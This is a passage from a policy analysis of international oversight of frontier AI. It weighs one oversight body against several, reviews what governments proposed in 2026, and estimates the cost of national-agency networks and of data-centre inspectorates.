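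Andersson Sundén and colleagues would have unusual compute readings trigger an inspection automatically, so that no one has to make an accusation. This is a good idea if the readings are accurate. If honest companies often have unexplained gaps of 5% in their compute accounts, a sensitive trigger would send inspectors to many of them, while a less sensitive one would miss small prohibited runs.

Random visits would help too, because nobody has to justify them. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If a country had 200 declared sites and inspectors made another 20 short-notice visits a year at random, each site would have a 10% annual chance of a visit. Undeclared sites would not be in the draw, so the head of the inspectorate should also be able to order a visit on a credible tip.

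### Refusal of access

North Korea refused the special inspection that the IAEA demanded in 1993 and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The inspectors had done their job by alerting other governments that something was wrong, but they could not make North Korea let them in.

Enforcement depends on powerful states. Wasil recounts that the UN Security Council imposed sanctions after the IAEA reported Iran, and that the sanctions led to a deal allowing extensive inspections. The United States left that deal in 2018. When the OPCW found Syria in violation in 2021, its members suspended some of Syria's rights, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger measures in the Security Council.

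The United States and China would be the main suspects under an AI treaty, and both can veto Security Council resolutions. An appeal to the Council would also be slow. A developer with 5,000 H100s could finish a prohibited model within a week, while diplomats were still negotiating inspectors' entry.

The parties would do better to agree in advance on the consequences of refusing inspectors. For example, a site that kept inspectors out for more than 24 hours would have to switch off its chips, and other parties would stop selling chips to that country until the inspectors got in. A great power could ignore these penalties, but it could no longer pass off a refusal as a misunderstanding about procedure.

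A government can delay a visiting team with excuses about visas or safety, which is a good reason to keep inspectors permanently at the largest sites. Expelling a resident team is a public act that other governments would notice the same day.

No arrangement will restrain a government that sees cheating as its best chance of lasting dominance. Daley considers a US-China agreement to declare and monitor large training runs, and argues that both sides would plausibly want it only if neither expected a small temporary lead to become a long-lasting monopoly. If one side came to expect such a monopoly, it would probably send the inspectors home, which would warn the other side.

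## One organisation or several, and which comes first

Governments could divide the six functions between national agencies and international staff in four main ways, each adding to the one before.

- In the *network-only division*, national agencies do all six functions under light coordination.
- The *network plus regulator audits* adds international auditors who check national regulators but not companies.
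- The *network plus compute accounts* adds an international unit that checks declarations of compute, mostly remotely.
- The *network plus inspectorate* adds international inspectors with a right to enter sites.

| Function | Network-only | Network plus regulator audits | Network plus compute accounts | Network plus inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Good enough, if a few analysts can handle company records | No change | Better figures on compute | No change |
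| Safety standards | National experts can write them, but nobody checks how regulators apply them | Good enough among allies | No change | Inspectors can check companies, which rivals would need |
| Shared evaluations | Good enough for released models | Auditors can check the testing laboratories | No change | Could cover rivals' unreleased models, if the treaty includes access to them |
| Incident reporting | Good enough for routine reports | A small unit can question a silent government | No change | Inspectors can visit the site of an incident |
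| Compute accounting | Good enough among allies | Auditors can sample the national registers | Good enough between rivals if the compute limit is high | Physical counts make hidden chips harder to conceal |
| On-site verification | National inspectors only | Auditors can watch national inspectors work | Occasional visits to fit meters | Good enough between rivals for counting chips, doubtful for reading code |

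Allies could manage nearly everything with the network and audits of regulators. Rivals would need one of the last two divisions for any compute limit they took seriously. None of the four definitions includes the small unit that questions silent governments, but it fits best with the auditors, who would already be asking governments difficult questions.

Scientific assessment hardly changes across the table, so a government that opposes inspectors has no good reason to delay it. The functions also need different members, since almost any state can nominate a scientist to a panel but only a few have data centres worth inspecting. This is a reason to doubt that one organisation should do everything, though there are also good arguments for combining the functions.

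### The case for one organisation

Inspectors need to work closely with the people who write the rules, because a committee with no experience of measuring compute might set a limit too low for anyone to check. The IAEA develops and checks nuclear safeguards, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would do the same for frontier models.

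Evidence also moves more easily inside one organisation. Suppose a company's compute accounts fail to balance in March, and in April a whistleblower tells the incident office that the company is hiding a project. If the accountants and the incident office belong to the same organisation, somebody could connect the two reports in an afternoon. Separate organisations would first need an agreement on sharing confidential reports, and the company's government might object to it.

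Cihon and colleagues add arguments from the history of other international regimes. If AI governance is spread over many organisations, each has to hire its own machine-learning experts, who are scarce, and poorer countries and campaign groups can't afford to attend all the meetings. Separate bodies can also work against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, so the switch created a serious problem for climate negotiators, and governments took almost three decades to fix it.

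A single organisation can also be powerful. Cihon and colleagues report that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules.

### The case for several

A scientific panel loses trust if its findings can lead directly to penalties. Brookings reports that the co-chairs of the UN's AI panel refused to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the panel's evidence. Sharing a director and a budget with inspectors would politicise it much more. A government facing an inspection would have a reason to attack the science, and companies would hesitate to give the panel records that might reach the inspectors. American pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, for much the same reason.

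If one treaty covers everything, a single veto can also stall all of it. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019, and the negotiations moved to the OECD. The proposal could move because it stood alone. If it had been one chapter of a treaty that also created inspectors, the panel would have had to wait until governments agreed on inspections.

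Large negotiations are slow even without a veto. In 1947, nineteen countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. The Uruguay Round of trade talks, begun in 1986, took 91 months to cut tariffs by 38% among 125 parties. The Uruguay Round also covered services and patents, so the two are not fully comparable, but a treaty on all six AI functions would also cover too many subjects at once.

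Cihon and colleagues describe a related dilemma, which is that an organisation will struggle to have both strict rules and nearly universal membership. Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the United States later left anyway. If the scientific panel and the inspectorate were separate organisations, the panel could have 193 members and the inspectorate could have a handful.

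Critics' last objection is that an agency that wants more nuclear power will be tempted to go easy on the industry. The IAEA's statute directs it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and also to make sure that its help serves no military purpose. The US Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly because the same officials were promoting and regulating nuclear power.

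Belfield nevertheless wants an AI agency to have the same dual mandate, with access to AI and help for poorer countries alongside the inspections. There is a strong political reason for this, because many governments would see little point in joining an organisation that offered them only inspections. In the consultations before the UN's Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many of the IAEA's 178 members joined for help with medicine, farming or power.

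### What to put together

The arguments for one organisation are strongest for standards, regulator audits, compute accounts and inspections, because the staff who do this work need one another's knowledge. They are weak for scientific assessment, because inspectors can read the scientific panel's published reports and the panel rarely needs to know what an inspector found in a particular building.

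The most sensible arrangement is therefore a separate scientific panel and a single inspectorate that can take on new powers as governments agree to them. Help for poorer countries could come from a separate fund with its own director, so that no organisation's budget depends on both promoting AI and criticising it. A treaty could still link the fund to the inspectorate by giving money only to countries that join the inspectorate.

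Cihon and colleagues point out that concentrating the checking in one place would give companies a single target for lobbying. They also note that scattering the work among many small bodies doesn't prevent capture, because powerful states can send delegates to every meeting. They conclude that a badly designed central body would be worse than a fragmented system, while a well-designed one could be better. Their paper dates from 2020, before national AI institutes existed, and draws its lessons mostly from trade and the environment. It is a good guide to what can go wrong, but it can't show how likely each failure is for AI.

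### Building capacity before powers

National agencies can start cooperating without a treaty, so most plans begin with a network. Deciding what should follow, and how soon, is harder. Belfield sets out five phases.

| Phase | What happens | Division it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National AI institutes evaluate the newest frontier models | Network-only |
| 2 | The institutes share data, test models together and perhaps specialise | Network-only |
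| 3 | Governments agree on common safeguards at AI summits, preferably with a permanent secretariat | Network-only |
| 4 | Monitors compare what companies publish with the rules and with independent findings, and try out remote monitoring | Roughly the network plus compute accounts |
| 5 | Inspectors carry out trial audits of large data centres | Network plus inspectorate, on trial |

The institutes have done the first of these and are partway through the second. So far their shared guidance covers only automated tests. Belfield's plan has no stage at which auditors check national regulators, because the proposed agency would check companies and data centres directly. Belfield treats this as a difference of degree from Trager and colleagues' plan to certify countries.

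In the fifth phase, inspectors would visit only the largest clusters, perhaps just to check for tampering with the remote monitoring. Members of a linked Secure Chips Agreement would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Chips go out of date quickly, so a country could not simply stockpile them and leave.

Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies without China, because of general hostility between the US and China, Chinese objections to American chip controls and fears of Chinese espionage. Leaving China out would make the agency much easier to set up. But allies need inspectors least, so the inspectorate would spend most of its time in places where regulator audits would probably have been enough.

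Belfield uses the IAEA as an example of slow growth. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and governments did not agree on the model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency was founded in 1957. Governments may not have that much time with AI. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

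Komaitis makes the strongest case against rushing to create an international institution. In September 2026 a mostly European group of leaders asked for more testing of frontier models and suggested a new international institution. Komaitis called the testing essential but argued that the institution needed more thought, because too few governments can test or challenge a frontier model at all. Governments without that ability depend on the companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies, and a new organisation in Geneva would not solve this.

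Once countries had their own testers, Komaitis would connect them through common standards, accreditation and agreed ways to access models. Local testers would also notice different things. A researcher in Nairobi may find problems with a language or a public service that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss.

Komaitis is right that capacity has to come early. An inspectorate could not hire experienced examiners if no national agency had trained any, and a country with no experts of its own could not judge an inspector's report.

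### How a network could get in the way

Under this approach, a network without powers may become a reason never to build an inspectorate, because ministers could point to its meetings and guidance whenever someone asked for more. Cihon and colleagues warn that an ineffective central body can block better ones, and that governments sometimes move a subject to a forum without real power to placate their voters. A network suits that purpose even better, because it costs little and provokes little opposition. Networks can also last for decades, and bank supervisors still use the ones they set up in the 1970s.

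The history of trade is more encouraging. Cihon and colleagues describe how the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and many smaller deals eventually came together in the WTO. But this took decades, and for much of that time governments mostly chose whichever forum suited them best, or did nothing. The IAEA's growth is weaker evidence for starting with a network than it seems, because the IAEA had its own staff and statute from the beginning. Its growth shows that a permanent organisation can gain powers, which is easier than creating a new organisation.

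To reduce the risk, governments should negotiate rights of access and try out meters while the institutes are still learning to test models. Training testers takes a year or two, but a treaty can take far longer. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. If governments wait until the network has proved inadequate to begin negotiating, they might get their inspectors a decade too late.

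The agreement that founds or renews a network should also set a date by which members must vote on adding regulator audits. It could name events that would bring the vote forward, such as a government keeping other members' testers away from a model for more than a month. Cihon and colleagues list periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses, under which an arrangement lapses unless governments renew it, as ways to keep institutions adaptable. A sunset clause on the whole network would be too risky, because governments that disliked oversight could let it expire.

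### What governments have asked for

Komaitis was answering *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal led by President Alexander Stubb of Finland and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. The first signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. By mid-October, Komaitis counted more than 30 signatory countries. Five of the ten members of NAAIMES were among the first to sign.

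The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. National agencies could do all of that under the network-only division. The signatories also ask UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when AI passes certain thresholds. This wording is vague, which probably made the text easier to sign. If verification means comparing chip records, the proposal matches the network plus compute accounts, and if it means sending inspectors, it matches the network plus inspectorate.

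*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the call by 22 September. The signatories were therefore mostly asking for checks on other countries' companies.

Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November, along with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Its text, which the Government of the Netherlands published, gives up depth for breadth. Governments and companies agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating models, publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and create a shared public repository. They recognised that NAAIMES could help make results comparable. Companies would meet safety standards overseen by national authorities, and the signatories would only explore whether a cooperation mechanism for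 incidents was needed.

This arrangement relies only on the network of national agencies, with no international staff and nobody checking the regulators. Its main achievement is that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed although their own government did not. Google and Meta were not listed as signatories.

Britain hopes to go further when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" with four parts: people keep control of AI, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public good. The Manchester summit will be in November, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026). Burnham has offered other countries help from the UK AI Security Institute, which is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami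 this December.

The independent experts would presumably come from national institutes or private firms, so the compact as announced also leaves oversight to a network, with no international inspectorate. The AI Security Institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not trying to impose requirements on developers and hoped that shared practice could later inform formal standards.

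Britain would also do badly in an international audit of regulators, because it has no regulator for frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the government had no legal power to demand access to models or to stop a company from deploying one. Any government that wants regulator audits would have to fix such gaps first. The committee has asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety in 2027, which could go further than Burnham's compact.

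### The United States and China

The US government has asked other governments not to create any new bodies. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported that a White House official set out this position before G20 ministers met in North Carolina on 1 September. Oversight was not among the six themes of the ministers' agreed statement, which included supply chains, skills and intellectual property (U.S. Department of Commerce, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement*, 2026).

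This position allows at most the network-only division, which the United States already accepts as a member of NAAIMES. American officials are not opposed to controlling AI companies, but they seem to want the control to stay in Washington. In June, an executive order set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before a release, and the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models.

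Some American executives want more international checking than their government does. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), at a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards and fast incident-reporting systems, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed systems that would let states assess frontier AI and verify what others were doing. Amodei's proposal would need at least the network plus compute accounts if it included China.

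China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). This position is compatible with any of the four divisions, and it does not mean China would let inspectors into a data centre. China could also veto any penalties that required Security Council approval.

China's own project is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Brookings reports that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026, and that its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation, so for now it promotes AI and does not fit any of the four divisions. A Chinese government research academy has separately invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models. That could grow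 into a second evaluation network alongside NAAIMES, and countries could then choose the less demanding one. The two networks could avoid this by accepting each other's test methods early.

G20 leaders will meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026). The G20 can't force governments to act, but Stan notes that they cite its agreed language when they act at home. A sentence in that language opposing new oversight bodies would make Britain's task in Manchester harder.

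The more important conversation at the G20 summit in Miami may happen outside the main meeting, between President Trump and President Xi. In *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, Patrick (2026) reported in July that, according to sources, the United States had hollowed out the agenda and saw the summit as a setting for the two to meet. If they ever agreed to limit large training runs, they would need compute accounts or inspectors that both sides trusted, whatever the rest of the G20 had signed.

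## What the work left to national agencies costs

Leaving oversight to a network of national agencies is appealing partly because it costs little. IPCC (2026) put the climate panel's 2025 spending at only 6.9 million Swiss francs, most of which pays for travel, meetings and a small office. The panel's authors each volunteer hundreds of hours, as Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* reports, while their universities and national laboratories keep paying their salaries.

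A network body's published budget shows what its secretariat costs. Its members contribute most of the other resources in kind, and nobody adds up the value of these contributions.

### What the published budgets leave out

| Body | Published cost | Secretariat staff | What others pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | CHF 6.9 million (2025) | 17 | Authors' and reviewers' time, technical support units, the two most senior posts |
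| Financial Stability Board (FSB) | CHF 15.2 million (year to March 2026) | 38 | Offices and IT, and the time of its members' officials |
| FATF | €12.9 million (about 2022) | 71, including staff on loan | The time of national assessors |

The FATF figures come from AML Intelligence's *FATF grows its budget by €1M to €12.9M last year*. The FSB, which coordinates national financial regulators, is unusually open about its costs. FSB (2026) includes the salaries of staff on loan in the FSB's spending, but leaves out the offices, accounting and IT that the Bank for International Settlements provides for free.

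Costs can also move in or out of a budget when nothing else has changed. IPCC (2025) proposed increasing the secretariat's 2026 budget by CHF 300,000, about 10%, because the World Meteorological Organization would stop providing some administrative services for free.

Governments also host the units that help the IPCC's authors with their technical work. Japan gave CHF 990,930 for one of them in 2024. If the other three cost as much, the four would cost about CHF 4 million a year, more than the CHF 3.2 million proposed for the secretariat.

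Experts' time is the largest hidden cost. IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026) records that more than 4,500 experts registered to review the first draft of one report, on cities. If each spent one eight-hour day on it, they gave 36,000 hours, or 22.5 full-time posts at 1,600 hours a year. At a full cost of $200,000 a post, that is $4.5 million, slightly more than the secretariat costs in a year.

The two AI assessments also rely on lent staff. The United Nations says three UN bodies provide the secretariat for its scientific panel on AI, and its *Open Call for Candidates* listed the panel's 40 positions as unpaid. Two institutes supply the 14 secretariat staff of the *International AI Safety Report*.

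### What national institutes cost

The AI Security Institute receives £66 million a year (about $89 million), according to its *About* page. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion. The government allotted it £240 million in 2025, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October.

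Other governments spend less. Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the predecessor of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee has approved a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding. When Canada launched its institute in 2024, it announced C$50 million over five years, or roughly US$7 million a year.

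The EU AI Office had 145 staff at the last count. At $200,000 to $400,000 per post, they would cost $29–58 million a year, though most of them enforce EU law or promote AI rather than test models.

Adding these budgets together would overstate the cost of a network. Britain would test models even if no other country did, so only the time its staff spend on joint work belongs in the estimate.

### The assumptions

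The estimate covers secretariat posts, national staff time spent on joint work, computing for shared tests, and secure communications, plus a small amount for travel. All the figures below are assumptions, some better supported than others.

| Assumption | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat post, per year | $250,000 | $500,000 | IPCC and FSB accounts |
| National post, per year | $200,000 | $400,000 | British pay and pensions, plus overheads |
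| Member governments or blocs | 10 | 10 | Present size of NAAIMES |
| One journey to a meeting | $5,000 | $5,000 | The IPCC's standard rate of CHF 4,000 |
| One hour on an H100 chip | $3 | $3 | Assumed rental price |
| Secure communications, per member per year | $100,000 | $500,000 | A guess |

This section converts pounds at $1.34, the rate that Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* used in October 2026, and assumes that one Swiss franc is worth $1.25.

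The FSB spends about CHF 400,000 ($500,000) per staff member, including travel and the US income tax of its American employees. The IPCC's secretariat costs roughly CHF 226,000 ($283,000) for each of the 14 people it appears to pay directly.

Suppose an evaluator at a national agency earns £100,000. The AI Security Institute adds 28.97% of salary for the pension, which brings the cost to about £129,000, or $173,000. Payroll taxes, a desk and a manager would take it past $200,000. The high figure allows for the salaries that institutes may need to offer to compete with AI companies.

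### Function by function

Scientific assessment costs an estimated $6–32 million in total. The low case has one office of 16 people, about the size of the IPCC's, and 30 writers who each give a quarter of their time. That is 400 hours a year, consistent with the "hundreds of hours" that IPCC authors give. In the high case, the UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* keep separate offices with 32 staff between them, and 70 experts give half their time. Authors make 100 to 400 journeys a year.

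A secretariat of four to ten people organises the drafting of safety standards, and each member lends one to three experts. Including 40 to 160 trips, this costs $3–18 million. The estimate excludes checks on regulators.

**Shared evaluations.** The secretariat and travel cost the same as for standards, but each member gives three to eight people. Computing costs are the hardest to estimate because a test can be almost any size. A modest joint test might use 100 H100s for two weeks, which is 33,600 chip-hours and costs about $100,000. A large one using 1,000 chips for the same time would cost about $1 million. Ten modest tests a year would cost $1 million and twenty large ones $20 million, which brings the cost of the whole function to $8–58 million.

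Companies might offer agencies free computing. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury. Accepting such gifts for safety tests would be a false economy, because the testers would then depend on the companies whose models they were judging.

**Incident reporting.** Serious incidents can happen at any hour, and keeping one desk staffed for all 8,760 hours of the year takes about five and a half people. The low case has six secretariat staff and the high case has twelve, enough for two desks. Each member also provides one to three people to receive foreign reports and answer questions, which brings the total cost to $4–18 million.

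**Compute accounting and on-site verification.** A secretariat of two to six people, with one or two officials in each member's agency, could match allies' registers of AI chips for $3–11 million. The estimate excludes national inspectors' salaries and the cost of collecting the registers, because a government with rules for frontier AI has to pay for both whether or not it has foreign partners.

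One secure system could serve all these functions, so the table counts it once.

| Annual cost, $ million | Secretariat | National staff time | Computing, travel and secure communications | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | 4.0–16.0 | 1.5–14.0 | 0.5–2.0 | 6.0–32.0 |
| Safety standards | 1.0–5.0 | 2.0–12.0 | 0.2–0.8 | 3.2–17.8 |
| Shared evaluations | 1.0–5.0 | 6.0–32.0 | 1.2–20.8 | 8.2–57.8 |
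| Incident reporting | 1.5–6.0 | 2.0–12.0 | 0.1–0.4 | 3.6–18.4 |
| Matching chip registers | 0.5–3.0 | 2.0–8.0 | 0.1–0.4 | 2.6–11.4 |
| Secure communications | – | – | 1.0–5.0 | 1.0–5.0 |
| **Network-only division** | **8.0–35.0** | **13.5–78.0** | **3.1–29.4** | **24.6–142.4** |

The network-only division would therefore cost about $25 million to $142 million a year. The secretariat accounts for only a quarter to a third of that, so a minister who looked only at its budget would miss most of the cost.

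The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much time the institutes will give to joint testing. Each extra person per member adds $2–4 million a year. Even the high total is less than the $161 million increase that Britain announced for its own institute in October.

### What governments would pay for anyway

An institute that left the network would keep testing models. The British institute has tested more than 30, according to the 2025–26 annual report of its parent department, DSIT, and the British government wants the results for its own purposes. An institute that left would also need its own testing methods and safety rules.

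If governments would pay anyway for the computing and for the national staff who work on evaluations and standards, the low total falls by $9 million and the high total by $64 million. Cooperation would then add about $16–78 million a year, mostly for the secretariat, the scientific assessment and the officials who handle incidents and chip registers.

This probably understates the added cost of cooperation, because agreeing on a method with nine foreign partners takes longer than choosing one alone. If governments would have paid for only half of that work anyway, cooperation would add $20–110 million.

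Cooperation can also save money. If all ten members ran the same modest test on the same ten models, they would spend about $10 million on computing. Running each test once and sharing the results would cost $1 million. The $9 million difference is a saving only if every member would otherwise have run the tests. The smaller institutes probably wouldn't have, so they would gain results they could not have afforded rather than save money.

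### Countries without an institute

The estimate assumes that each member already has an institute or office with people to lend, but most countries don't. A government without one can build an institute, lend a few people to another country's, or rely on what other countries publish.

A small institute the size of Canada's would cost about $7 million a year. Lending three people to a larger institute would cost $0.6–1.2 million, and they would learn how to question a company's safety tests. For a country the size of the Netherlands, lending people looks like the better first step. Relying on published results would cost almost nothing, but the government would have no one who could judge their quality.

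Many poorer countries could not afford even the three people. The IPCC spends most of its money on bringing representatives of developing countries and economies in transition to its meetings. It paid for 251 of the 700 people who attended its authors' meeting in Paris in December 2025. An AI network would need similar funding to include members beyond the rich countries. Paying for three posts in each of twenty countries would cost $12–24 million a year, which is not in the total above. At the low end, this would raise the cost of the network by half.

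### Whether the money would keep coming

Voluntary funding is the weak point of the cheap model. The IPCC received CHF 3.8 million in 2025 and spent CHF 6.9 million. Inside Climate News reports that its trust fund has shrunk by roughly 30% in recent years, partly because it lost American funding. The United States had supplied about 30% of the contributions recorded since 1989. If contributions stay at the 2025 level and work goes ahead as planned, the IPCC expects to run out of money by the end of 2028, before it finishes its current reports.

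An AI network could avoid this by charging its ten members a fixed fee for the secretariat, averaging $0.8–3.5 million each. The larger risk is that governments can withdraw staff without a budget vote. If Britain supplied half of the testers and then needed them at home, the secretariat would still have its money but the joint tests would stop. Members should therefore pledge both staff and money for several years at a time.

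## What an inspectorate costs, and the total for each division

An inspectorate pays its own staff, so its published budget covers more of its true cost than a network body's does. But no existing inspectorate visits data centres, and the cost of visiting a nuclear plant is a poor guide to the cost of those visits.

### Three existing budgets

The IAEA and the OPCW send inspectors to nuclear and chemical sites, while the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) mostly runs sensors. Its stations around the world monitor for nuclear explosions and sample the air for radioactive traces, so it is more like a system for metering chips than one for inspecting buildings.

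Inspections are only part of the IAEA's work. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allocates €171.4 million of a €442.1 million regular budget to nuclear verification in 2026. It lists another €51 million of verification work and equipment that the agency can fund only if governments volunteer the money. The OPCW will spend €33.2 million of its €82.9 million budget on verification in 2026 (OPCW, 2025). The CTBTO's 2026 budget is $139.3 million.

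The table converts euros at $1.17, the rate implied by the totals in CTBTO (2025). It divides each organisation's 2026 budget by the latest available count of its work, so the years don't match exactly.

| | IAEA verification | OPCW verification | CTBTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $201 million | $39 million | $139 million |
| Inspectors | About 275 | About 100 | None permanently on duty |
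| Work in a year | Over 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites | 210 industrial inspections | 293 certified stations |
| Cost per inspection | $67,000 | $185,000 | – |
| Cost per site | $154,000 | – | $475,000 per station |
| Cost per inspector | $730,000 | $390,000 | – |

The OPCW column has no cost per site because the organisation visits only some of the plants open to inspection each year. The CTBTO has no cost per inspection because nobody can demand an inspection until its treaty is in force.

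The CTBTO also gives an idea of what it takes to build a monitoring system. Its budgets since 1997 add up to about $3.1 billion. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that 293 of a planned 321 stations are certified and that more than 130 needed maintenance or technical support during the year. Some of the equipment is past its design life.

### Why the averages mislead

Most of the cost of an IAEA inspection is for people and equipment that support the inspectors. The divisions that deal with individual countries receive €68.6 million, two-fifths of the verification budget. The rest goes to instruments, laboratories, analysis, computer systems and management. One more visit therefore costs much less than the average. The OPCW plans 31 more industrial inspections in 2027 than in 2026, and its verification budget rises by €963,000. If the whole increase paid for those inspections, each would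 cost about $36,000, a fifth of the average.

The average cost per verification can also change when the number of verifications stays about the same. An IAEA fact sheet for an earlier year lists 3,011 verifications on a regular budget of €138.6 million. The agency now carries out about the same number for nearly a quarter more money.

The cost per site does not show how little time inspectors spend at most sites. Nuclear Engineering International reported that they spent just over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, or about 11 days per site. Nuclear sites range from large fuel plants to places that hold only a little material. An AI agency that visited only the largest data centres would have no small sites to lower its average.

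The cost per inspector is so high because it also covers the staff who support them. IAEA's *Safeguards* (2022) puts the safeguards department's staff at about 870, or 2.2 other people for every inspector. Some of them analyse samples of dust and uranium, which an AI inspectorate would not need to do, but it would need computers to rerun companies' computing jobs and people to keep those computers secure.

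### From visits to inspectors

The work inspectors would do is a good starting point for estimating the cost. An *inspector-day* is one inspector working at a site for one day.

*Inspector-days = sites × visits per site × inspectors per team × days per visit*

*Inspectors needed = inspector-days ÷ field days per inspector*

Suppose an agency visits 200 data centres four times a year, and each time sends four people for five days. That makes 16,000 inspector-days. If each inspector can spend 100 days a year in the field, the agency needs 160 inspectors.

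One hundred days in the field per inspector is optimistic. Inspectors also have to prepare for visits, train and write reports. In 2021, around 280 IAEA inspectors spent just over 14,600 days in the field, or 52 days each. At that rate, the same programme would need 308 inspectors, more than the IAEA has for the whole world.

Shorter visits would help most. Counting a few hundred chips and checking seals might take two days, and rerunning sample jobs could continue after the team had left.

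| Programme | Inspector-days | Inspectors at 100 field days | Inspectors at 52 field days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 sites, four visits, four people, five days | 16,000 | 160 | 308 |
| The same, with two-day visits | 6,400 | 64 | 123 |
| 2,000 sites, four visits, four people, five days | 160,000 | 1,600 | 3,077 |
| 2,000 sites, one visit, two people, two days | 8,000 | 80 | 154 |

Permanent presence is far more expensive. Staffing one post around the clock takes five and a half people, so two posts at each of 200 sites would need about 2,200 people, two and a half times the staff of the IAEA's safeguards department. At $250,000 to $500,000 a person, the range used above for international staff, they would cost $550 million to $1.1 billion a year. Two posts at each of the 20 largest sites would need about 220 people and cost $55–110 million a year.

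### How many data centres there are

The figure of 200 sites is an assumption, and public data don't yet allow a proper count. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in its tally to particular data centres.

By this tally, 200 sites could hold all the chips only if they averaged about 100,000 each. If the average were 10,000, there would be about 2,000 sites, and the original schedule of visits would need ten times as many inspectors. There are probably between 200 and 2,000 large sites, plus many small ones.

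An agency could cover 2,000 sites by visiting most of them rarely. The schedule in the last row of the table needs only half as many inspectors as the one in the first row, but two people would visit each site for two days a year. A company that wanted to cheat would then have plenty of time to do it between visits.

Moving chips into fewer buildings would be a better way to save money. The draft treaty described earlier would require owners to bring any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents to a declared site. If this reduced the number of sites from 2,000 to 200, the agency could still visit each site for five days four times a year with 1,440 fewer inspectors. Counting one support worker per inspector, at $250,000 a post, that would save $720 million a year. But companies would pay for the move, and they often spread their data centres out for good reasons, such as the supply of electricity.

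### What inspectors would have to earn

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers working on frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million. Several very rich private employers would compete for AI inspectors, while few compete for nuclear inspectors.

Good technicians can do most of the work, such as counting chips, checking seals and testing meters, and governments can hire them at ordinary international salaries. It costs more to hire people who can decide which computing jobs to rerun and tell when a company's explanation makes no sense.

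If one inspector in each team of four were such an engineer, the agency in the first example would need 40. Raising their salaries from $130,000 to $500,000 would add about $15 million a year, and raising them to $3 million would add $115 million. Paying all 160 inspectors $500,000 would add $59 million. So the agency can afford some well-paid specialists, but it can't match the highest salaries on the market. It would have to rely on people who want to do public work for a few years, or on experts lent by national AI institutes, though American and Chinese experts would probably have to stay out of each other's data centres.

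Keeping good staff would also save money. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say this already causes a brain drain. An AI inspectorate with the same rule would keep paying to train people who then leave to work for the companies it inspects.

### The cost of inspections

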